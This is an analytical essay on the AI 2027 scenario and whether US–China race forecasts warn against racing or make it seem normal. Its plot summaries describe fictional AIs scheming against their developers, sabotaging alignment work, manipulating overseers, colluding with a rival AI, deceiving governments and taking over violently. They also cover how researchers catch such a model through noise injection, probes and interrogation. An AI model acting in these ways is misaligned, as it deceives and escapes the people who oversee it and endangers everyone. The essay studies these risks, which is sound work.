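# US–China AI race scenarios by former OpenAI staff: do they warn against racing or normalize it?

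## The scenarios, their authors and the dispute about their effect

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story with dated events, set in the near future, in which a leading American company and a leading Chinese one compete to build AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he founded in autumn 2024. Late in the story, the plot splits into a "race" ending, which is a catastrophe for humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, which goes better. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that interviewed Kokotajlo on its podcast, estimated that about a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

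Readers disagree about how such a story affects the events it describes. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offer it as a forecast and hope it proves wrong. Their critics reply that a vivid account of two countries racing, told as a best guess about the future, makes a race seem unavoidable and therefore more likely.

The other widely read account of this race by a former OpenAI employee is *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. At OpenAI, Aschenbrenner worked on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while Kokotajlo worked on governance. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should win the race, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors claim only to predict one.

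### What the terms mean

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's forecasts also use two earlier milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that its developer would sooner lay off every human software engineer than stop using AI to write software. The project defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Newspapers tend to quote a date for one milestone as if it were a date for another.

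A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers meant to give it. *AI 2027* explains that a company can write rules for a model and train the model on them, but cannot look inside it to confirm that the training worked. A model that has internalized the rules and one that follows them only for now, as a means to something else, can behave identically in every test.

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, meaning a concrete, dated story of how events might unfold. The team offers it as a best guess, not a plan. Detail gives people definite hypotheses to argue with, but as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The team worked one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop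 exercises (four-hour games that simulate the arrival of AGI) and on comments from more than 100 people. They still call the task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go.

The last term, the race narrative, is the claim that the US and China are competing to build superintelligence first and that the winner gains lasting dominance. In written testimony to a US House committee in June 2025, Beall (2025) said the US was in two races with China. The first is a contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage through AI, of a kind great powers have had before. The second is a race to superintelligence, which has no precedent and gets less attention. People often present the plentiful evidence for the first race as evidence for the second, but a government can subsidise chip factories and want its companies to sell more software without intending to build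 superintelligence.

### Who wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo is the only former OpenAI staff member among the five authors. He worked on scenario planning in the company's governance division from 2022 to 2024. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, and he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising it. The refusal put roughly $2 million of his equity at risk. He confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his vested equity, though 80,000 Hours introduces him as having given it up, a common error.

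The other authors came from outside OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard and once worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant. Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and forecasts AI chip production. These three and Kokotajlo wrote the content, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote it in a livelier style. Alexander describes himself as a part-time volunteer in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The acknowledgements list other former OpenAI staff, including Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, as readers of drafts.

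Still, the label stuck to Kokotajlo's name because hardly any readers can check a claim about what an AI company will do internally in 2027, so most judge it by who makes it. A former insider has had access, and *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among its inputs, alongside trend extrapolation and wargames. His history also makes him seem sincere. People who dismiss talk of superintelligence usually call it marketing, a charge that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors try to answer in a footnote. That charge is harder to bring against someone who was ready to lose $2 million in order to criticise the company. By September 2026 his standing was high enough that he was testifying before a Senate subcommittee, as the AI Futures Project records.

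His best credential as a forecaster doesn't come from OpenAI. In an earlier scenario, written in August 2021 before he joined, he anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step in writing. Working at OpenAI could teach him how an American AI company behaves under pressure, but much less about Beijing. In an August 2026 review of the scenario's accuracy, the AI Futures Project wrote, "We aren't China experts". His OpenAI background therefore adds almost no authority to the scenario's account of China, the half of the story that most affects whether there is a race at all.

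The team's own policy preferences are a smaller complication for its claim to be only predicting. Larsen had led an advocacy group, and in July 2026 he was lead author of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the project describes as illustrating its recommendation to US policymakers. This does not make the 2025 forecast dishonest, but a reader may reasonably ask whether those preferences influenced the choice of story.

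### How the dates have moved

The title has caused a good deal of trouble. In 2025, the year 2027 was the authors' *mode*, the single year they thought most likely for AGI. Their *median*, the date by which they put the chance at 50%, was later. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives every other year less, and spreads most of the remainder over the following decades. For that person, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI is still much more likely than not to come later.

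Lifland said on AXRP that the timeline started out close to Kokotajlo's median. He said that median had moved later by the time of publication, though nearly everyone on the team still regarded 2027 as at or near the most likely year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, gives figures that support his account and show how far apart the two main forecasters were when they began.

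| When stated | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begun) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

*The Guardian*, *The Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Washington Post* reported the later dates as a retreat, but they compared the old mode with newer median-based figures, which exaggerated the change. In the same post, the project objected to this comparison but admitted that it had never displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had added a note about the mode to the foreword of *AI 2027* only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

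The forecasters then reversed direction and shortened their timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's near mid-2029 and Lifland's near mid-2033. The main cause was data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, in human working time. Kokotajlo had assumed that this length was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was doubling every four. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

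A reader's comment under that August post on the AI Futures Project blog gives the numbers Kokotajlo charted. His median for AGI was November 2028, his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, and his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. The comment is second-hand, but it fits a later account of his views. In November 2026 Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20%. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research during 2027. If these figures are right, his median moved more than two years later and then most of the way back, and is now close to where it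 was when *AI 2027* appeared.

The authors also compare the scenario with events. In April 2026 they estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Both estimates are self-assessments, and they are not strictly comparable, because between April and August the authors dropped predictions whose dates had passed. Overall, it seems fair to say that the scenario is running late, but not extremely late.

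So far, the forecast has done well on how quickly AI would improve and how far China would trail, but badly on whether China's government would join the race on schedule. The AI Futures Project was pleased with its chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, but judged the next one, "China Wakes Up", "more of a miss". In it, the Chinese leadership commits fully to AI and begins to nationalise the country's AI research, which has not happened as far as the project can tell. Its estimate of the technical gap was more accurate. It had put the leading Chinese company about six months behind, and the figure it cites for 2026 is about seven.

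The August post also made a change that got little attention. The project now states its forecasts on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Previously its members had not settled the point, and some had assumed one thing while their supporting documents implied the other. The new rule is clearer, but people tend to drop such conditions when they repeat a forecast. Patel opened the November conversation by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that *unless* the companies slowed down substantially, humans would probably lose control to misaligned AIs.

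### The question in dispute

In another footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors note that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction in order to make it come true. They deny doing so and write, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" There is no good reason to doubt them, but a sincere forecast can still change what people do in a direction its authors dislike. The dispute is therefore about whether publishing *AI 2027* and scenarios like it has made the United States and China more or less likely to race to superintelligence.

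A scenario could have a *warning effect*, making racing less likely by showing readers how it would harm them, or a *normalization effect*, making racing more likely by leading readers to treat it as expected, ordinary or unavoidable. Readers' alarm alone does not show which effect a scenario has, since a frightened reader may want a treaty or may want to beat China in the race.

The same scenario can warn some readers against racing and normalize it for others. A congressional aide might read the race ending and ask how inspectors could verify a limit on AI development. A defence official might read the same pages, in which Chinese spies plan to steal an American company's best model, and ask for more money and fewer delays. Counting readers on each side would not show which effect is larger, because very few of them decide on export controls, safety rules or talks with Beijing, and one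 official with that power could outweigh most of the million people who visited the website.

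## How AI 2027 tells the race and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, a committee must decide whether to race China or slow down. Everyone dies in the ending where it chooses to race, while humanity survives if it slows down. The United States and China go on racing in both endings, however, and AI systems rather than diplomats finally arrange the peace. To judge whether the story warns against a race or normalizes one, readers have to look at how the race starts, what keeps it going and who gets a chance to stop it.

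### How the race begins

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones: OpenBrain, the American leader, and DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart. By late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's biggest data centres and concentrating on AI that can speed up AI research. It wants to win what the AI Futures Project calls "twin arms races", one against China and one against American rivals that trail by three to nine months. China's leaders do not decide to race until at least half a year later.

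AI 2027 describes the pace of research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. (AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to added computing power, or compute.) The multiplier climbs from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 25 in August. The characters treat a short lead as decisive because, at a multiplier of 25, two months of work on algorithms is worth about four years of work without AI help.

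China enters the story from a weak position in mid-2026, in the chapter that the team later marked as a miss. It has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. Its chips are a mix of smuggled ones, older ones and domestic ones about three years behind the best. The General Secretary prefers manufacturing to software and has been trying to avoid a big push on AI. After hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race, he begins to nationalise Chinese AI research around DeepCent. He also creates a secure zone for it at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and more than 80% of the country's new AI chips go there. Some Party members begin discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where the best chips are made.

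In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up OpenBrain's newest model. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, take roughly 4% of the weights from each, and finish in under two hours. The US President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has already cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

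By August, American companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, while China's share has fallen to 10%. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent is working at half OpenBrain's pace. Both governments are still terrified of losing the race. The White House believes it must keep building more capable AI or suffer a catastrophic defeat, so it asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. Diplomats also consider an arms control treaty, since large data centres are hard to hide and past nuclear agreements could serve as a starting point, but the administration would rather extend its lead.

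In AI 2027, China is interested in a treaty because it fears losing the race, but its overtures to American diplomats "lead nowhere". AI 2027 gives the episode half a sentence and doesn't explain who turned China down or why.

### Who could stop it

Very few people in the story are in a position to stop OpenBrain. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland rule out Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and say they don't know enough about what is going on. Britain doesn't know either, because although OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute never sees the models kept in-house. In July 2027, the trailing American companies lobby for immediate regulation, mainly because they are losing, but OpenBrain already has the President's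 support. The public dislikes the company (25% approve of it and 60% disapprove) but has no way to act on that until someone leaks information.

Secrecy shapes much of the plot of AI 2027. In early 2027, only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, along with the Chinese spies among them. After China steals the model, the government demands security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will become whistleblowers. A measure meant to keep secrets from China therefore also removes the insiders most likely to object. AI 2027 gives these removals only one sentence, but they matter because by autumn the decision whether to slow down belongs to OpenBrain's leaders and the White House.

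### The vote of October 2027

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, knows it, and is willing to scheme against the company. Researchers catch it through indirect evidence. When they add random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

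The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, bring back the older Agent-3 and use it to design a less capable system that people can understand. The leaders are interested. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so they worry that a pause would give China the lead, and with it control over the future.

In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to *The New York Times*. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials, and the researchers present their case to it. Those who want to continue reply that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government either sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. They say both options seem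 "extreme and unlikely", which puts a treaty with China in the same category as an attack on it, even though China has publicly joined the calls for a pause that same month.

The CEO responds to the warning by suggesting a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at nearly full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, because of fear of misalignment and intense public pressure. If the same ten people vote in both endings, two of them switching sides would account for the difference.

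### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 behaves more carefully. Its main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, which it builds to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following the company's rules. OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November 2027. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it gives the Oversight Committee the kind of evidence that will make the members trust it.

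That same month in AI 2027, China seeks a deal. DeepCent is now three months behind. The General Secretary understands that an advanced enough American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers' arguments about misalignment have scared him. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public supports negotiating, but the race continues after OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods.

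The timing makes this refusal look at least as bad as the October vote. AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, so the President turns down a pause only weeks before it is too late. In October the committee could at least tell itself that the US would be slowing down alone, but by November China is offering to slow down too.

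After that, the AIs keep the race going for their own purposes. During 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments waive regulations in special economic zones where AIs direct the factories, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, also has misaligned goals. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two AIs agree to back each other against the humans.

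In 2029 the governments announce a peace. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The deal is a sham, because Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. Once it is running, it has no rival. It spends months earning people's trust while its factories spread. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way and releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

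Neither China nor the United States wins this race. The rivalry makes American leaders unwilling to stop while they still can and later gives the AIs a pretext for demanding weapons and factories.

### The slowdown ending

After the other vote, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had been communicating, so that they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate copies of Agent-4 and question each one about its past work. The copies can't agree on a story and tell contradictory lies, which is enough for the company to shut the model down. OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which reasons in written English that people can follow. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without someone noticing. It is also less capable, with a progress multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70.

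The capture of Agent-4 is rather convenient, since it isn't obvious why a model that outclasses every human researcher and runs the company's cybersecurity would let itself be caught. The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes this part of the plot. It also drops the assumption that a single company dominates American AI, since several were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two domestic rivals only a month behind. A company that paused there would lose its lead to another American company before DeepCent caught up.

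In *AI 2027*, the President ends domestic competition in November 2027, as DeepCent is catching up. He uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in the name of national security, to effectively shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals. He sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this is possible only because the companies' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, they accept token payments, and they join the management of the merged project.

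The choice to slow down saves humanity, but the slowdown is a short pause inside one project. By January 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2, that roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October 2027. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

China never slows down. Its leaders know about Agent-4 and suspect that DeepCent's model has the same problem, but they can't see how to investigate properly without falling further behind. They give in to wishful thinking and pick an alignment method that takes little time, and the method fails.

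In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3, a newer model, for strategic advice, and it describes three options. The United States could hold its AI back and let China overtake it. It could race hard until it is strong enough to crush China, at the risk of a war that might go nuclear. Or it could make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and leaves more time to handle the technology safely. After consulting his advisers, the President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose", which AI 2027 borrows from the investor Marc Andreessen. He reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

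The October argument against slowing down comes up again in April, and this time it succeeds. Safer-3 has designed Safer-4, a superintelligence whose alignment the human researchers can't judge for themselves, because AIs wrote most of the tests and the safety case. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and "the US must prevail", so OpenBrain carries on. Safer-4 turns out to be loyal. OpenBrain's reasoning under pressure is hard to distinguish from the reasoning behind the decision that kills everyone in the other ending. The outcome is different because the researchers have spent the winter doing better alignment work, and that work happens to succeed.

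The treaty comes in July 2028. DeepCent-2 secretly confesses to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their relative strength, and DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of those resources. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, will enforce these secret terms. The two AIs also draft a decoy treaty for the public that gives both countries almost everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Crowds in both countries welcome the peace treaty, which the White House knows is a trick on the Chinese government.

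Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, which the superintelligences have been planning for years, and China holds elections. Countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under US control.

Even this may not be a victory for the American public, because the real power lies with the enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project says the committee's members could plausibly hand control back to democratic institutions or keep it indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox, in a 2026 post for a podcast episode about the team's later work, describe the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.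 Their description is somewhat firmer than the appendix, but it is better than "the happy ending".

### The deals that fail

Humans never negotiate a halt in either ending, although they have several opportunities.

| Date | Part of the story | What is on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Before the split | China approaches US diplomats about arms control | The overtures lead nowhere |
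| October 2027 | Before the split | China joins international calls for a pause | No agreement follows |
| November 2027 | Race ending | China offers major concessions for a pause treaty | The President refuses |
| December 2027 | Slowdown ending | China wants both countries to slow down | Talks produce nothing, and the US tightens export controls |
| February 2028 | Slowdown ending | Safer-3 lists a compromise among the President's options | He chooses to race |
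| June 2028 | Slowdown ending | The US offers tests to show that DeepCent-2 is misaligned | China runs them, the model passes, and the talks stall |

AI 2027 portrays China as aggressive. China steals Agent-2, prepares to invade Taiwan and, in December 2027, considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. In June 2028, it also refuses to let the Americans inspect its model because it suspects a ruse. China keeps asking for a deal mostly because it is losing, and the United States keeps declining mostly because it is ahead or expects to be.

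Still, the size of the lead matters surprisingly little to the American decision. OpenBrain's leaders think a two-month lead is too thin to risk a pause, but when the lead is three months, they see no reason to stop while winning. In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, the two countries' AIs are about level, and neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. Two months later OpenBrain is slightly ahead again, and the President goes for outright victory. No position in this race would lead the Americans to stop, which is a fairly bleak picture of how governments reason and could make readers think that asking the Americans to stop is pointless.

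AI 2027 allows that a deal may be technically possible. By December 2027 in the scenario, both countries have been working on ways to enforce one, and the AI Futures Project goes through the options in an appendix. Inspectors could check that chips are switched off, which would be the most reliable method but would idle a vast amount of expensive hardware. Alternatively, each country could fit its chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are computing. Either side might hide a few data centres, but a secret site with 5% of the old compute could do research only about 5% as fast, so modest cheating would not matter much in the short run.

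The obstacle is political. *AI 2027* claims that two frightened governments would not agree to stop, which may be right, but it supports this claim much less well than its claims about chips. Long supplements back its figures on compute, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security, but none covers diplomacy. Tabletop exercises informed the plot, but the December talks fail in a couple of sentences, and the August overtures in less.

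The slowdown ending also contains a good argument against the people who vote to continue in the race ending, who say that a pause would give China the lead and control of the future. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain pauses and loses its lead. It regains the lead by February 2028 because it now has five times DeepCent's compute and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. The White House had already drawn up the plan to merge the compute in August, before the vote. By AI 2027's own numbers, then, the United States could pause without losing its lead for good. A safety advocate can take this as proof that the fear of China was exaggerated, but it will please a hawk just as much, since the United States recovers from the pause in the story by overpowering its competition.

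### How the authors wrote the two endings

The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result. They then wrote a second branch to show a more hopeful way things could go. It starts from the same point in October 2027, with the same problems, including a misaligned Agent-4 and a dangerous concentration of power. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this ending was harder to write because they were steering towards a good outcome from a bad situation.

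The race ending is what the authors found most plausible, while the slowdown ending is their guess at the most likely route assuming humans remain in control. Someone could accept that guess and still think humans are unlikely to remain in control, so the two 6–4 votes don't mean the endings are equally likely.

The two endings split late, which also helps explain why the hopeful one is an American victory. By October 2027 China has stolen a model, both countries have moved forces around Taiwan, and at least one attempt at arms control has failed. A hopeful branch that split off in early 2026 could have had years to negotiate a treaty, but this one has only weeks. Humanity survives because of a short pause and a very large American advantage in compute.

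In an expandable box at the branch point, headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", the AI Futures Project says that it prefers the decision to slow down over the decision to race, but does not endorse many of the choices in either branch. In the last appendix, it adds that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment and shows people muddling through with some luck. Neither passage lists the choices it doesn't endorse, so readers can't tell from them whether it objects to refusing a compromise with China, merging the American companies, deceiving Beijing, or all of these.

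In the box, the group promised policy recommendations "quite different from what is depicted here", and it published them fifteen months later. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. In the slowdown ending, the President instead concentrates power by combining five companies' compute into one.

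AI 2027 does single out the AI companies as an audience that might take its endings as a plan. Its last appendix says that many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and it asks the companies to publish scenarios of their own. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that most of the companies are arguably aiming for something closer to the *race* ending, because they believe their AIs won't be misaligned in the first place. They gather from private conversations that most people at these companies don't expect to need a slowdown.

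## The case that the scenario warns

In Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), a podcast interview about scenario writing, Kokotajlo says that many people at the AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* to happen but are too busy making it happen to write about it. If he is right, the people who know most about the race are mostly silent, and everyone else has little chance to object. The case for publishing the scenario is that it tells the public what insiders expect and so gives people a better chance to object.

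### What the authors say they want

In the introduction to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. In footnote 4 to that sentence, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they do not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the story won't come true.

Defenders sometimes rely too heavily on this footnote. In *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called S.K. cites it alongside Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI over safety. The critic replies that resigning shows at least one serious disagreement with OpenAI, but doesn't show that he abandoned the company's assumptions. That seems fair. The footnote is good evidence of what the authors intended, but critics can accept all of it and still worry about the scenario's effect.

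The introduction states a second aim, to start a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". So the authors want the forecast to change what people do, though they leave readers to work out how.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors hoped others would write rival scenarios, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes. He told Sun that about 15 entries came in, mostly of very low quality. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance. The poor response weakened the case that the scenario warns, because Kokotajlo was counting on many branching scenarios to show readers that the future is uncertain. Most readers instead saw a single story with a fork near the end.

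Yoshua Bengio, whom *AI 2027* describes as the world's most-cited computer scientist, recommends the scenario on its website. He writes that nobody has a crystal ball, and that this type of writing can help people notice important questions and illustrate the impact of emerging risks. This is a narrow endorsement, since someone could agree with it and still think the forecast was wrong.

### The argument in steps

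The authors never set out the argument in one place. Put together from the website and the interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. People discount a risk that they hear about only in general terms.
2. A dated sequence of events shows them who makes which decision, and when.
3. In the race ending, the winner dies along with the loser, so even someone who badly wants America to beat China has a reason not to race.
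4. Readers who grasp this years ahead can act before the choice has shrunk to one committee vote.

The authors offer no psychological research for the claim about general risks, although it is plausible. They complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and Sun observes that most people have a sense that AI might be scary and big but would rather not think about it. The concrete version did get attention. JD Vance, the US Vice President, appeared to refer to it in an interview the month after it came out, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. But a warning has to do more than get attention, and website traffic doesn't measure how many visitors became more cautious.

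The claim that a sequence of events shows where decisions are made is much stronger, partly because it doesn't depend on the dates being right. A member of Parliament who thinks superintelligence is 30 years away could still ask whether today's agreements contain the loophole that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, uses to withhold its best models from Britain's AI institute.

Kokotajlo gives another example, from an unpublished scenario he wrote while at OpenAI. He realised that once one company pulled ahead, its rivals would have reason to raise a fuss about safety, because they would no longer expect to win. The trailing companies do this in *AI 2027*, but too late. A legislator could reasonably conclude that safety rules have to be in place before there is a clear leader. An abstract statement about "race dynamics" would probably not have produced this lesson, and the authors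 found it only by working through the events in order.

The race ending has also persuaded at least some readers that winning the race offers no protection. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sums it up in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) as the ending in which everyone dies because the US cares too much about beating China to value humanity's safety. That is the message the authors would want him to take from it. But he disputes how everyone dies, arguing that the biological attack is far from certain to succeed because the scenario gives extraordinary new technology to only one side, when defenders would have it too.

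His objection matters because the scenario can deter racing only if readers believe in its catastrophe. If they think that a superintelligence would probably be aligned, or that humans could probably defend themselves against it, they will read the race ending as a story about one badly run project. They might then decide that the United States should race more carefully rather than not race.

*AI 2027* came out thirty months before the fictional vote, which gives readers time to act early. In the slowdown ending, public pressure helps change the vote, but it builds only after a whistleblower comes forward. The authors hope that readers who already know what to ask about won't have to wait for a leak.

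### Kokotajlo's answer to the charge

When Sun asked about self-fulfilling prophecies, Kokotajlo said he was worried that AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their pitch decks to raise money and go faster. He added that they would probably also cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or to a less careful competitor. He said that this "does keep me up at night a bit".

His first defence was that the companies are rationalising what they already wanted to do and would cite something else if *AI 2027* didn't exist. He doubts that it makes much difference to their fundraising or behaviour. His second was that the benefits are "just incredibly worth it", because people who think about where AI is heading are more likely to notice the dangers and steer away. He compared silence to being on a bus heading for a cliff and telling the passengers not to mention it in case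 the driver hits the accelerator.

It is hard to argue that the same document has almost no effect when it does harm and a large effect when it does good. Kokotajlo's best answer would be that it affects different people in each case. AI companies have already thought about the race and invested billions of dollars in it, so one more argument for speed adds little. Most voters haven't thought about it at all, and a first vivid account could change their minds. This answer works fairly well for companies and the public but badly for governments, because a defence official who has never considered superintelligence is as easy to influence as any other newcomer, and could be influenced in either direction.

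The bus comparison is also misleading in one respect. A bus has one driver, who would presumably brake if he saw the cliff, whereas *AI 2027* describes the United States and China each accelerating because of the other. A warning helps if both countries can hear it and each can see the other slowing down. If only one believes the warning, it still has to worry about the other.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* discusses, at more length, another kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, in which AI models learn to behave badly by reading stories about AIs that behave badly. Researchers at Anthropic have produced this effect in the laboratory. They trained one version of the company's model Claude on fake documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat on its tasks, and another on documents describing it as honest. The first version cheated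 more, but even fairly simple further training on how to behave removed most of the tendency.

The project adds that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" of the text that shapes a model. That is a good reply about models, which learn from almost everything ever written, but not about human readers, because a senator might only ever read one scenario about superintelligence.

### Can a successful warning be accurate?

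A self-defeating forecast turns out wrong because people believed it. Suppose a city's traffic office predicts gridlock on Friday, so thousands of drivers take the train and the roads are clear. The forecast was wrong but useful. *AI 2027* is in a similar position, since it says it aims to be accurate and hopes to be wrong.

Accuracy and effective warning conflict less when the forecast is a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disastrous race would be 80% if nobody published a forecast, and that every ten points of published risk lead people to reduce the real risk by five. A forecaster who publishes 80% lowers the real risk to 40%, so the forecast is twice the true figure. A forecaster who allows for the reaction solves *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p* and publishes about 53%, which is still correct after everyone has read it. The accurate forecast reduces the risk, but the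 exaggerated one reduces it more, at least the first time.

That gives anyone who wants to prevent a disaster a motive to exaggerate. Kokotajlo has a decent argument against doing so. He told Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because the writer is trying to entertain or prove a point, whereas he and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* without any particular lesson in mind. If readers thought the team had made the ending worse to scare them, they would have little reason to take the scenario more seriously than a film.

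A story is harder to adjust than a percentage, though, because it has to follow one course of events. Nobody in *AI 2027* appears to have read the scenario. The simplest explanation is that the authors didn't expect one website to change history, which is consistent with publishing it. If they thought the warning had, say, a 10% chance of averting the race, the most likely future would still be one in which it failed, but that chance would be well worth more than half a year of work by five people.

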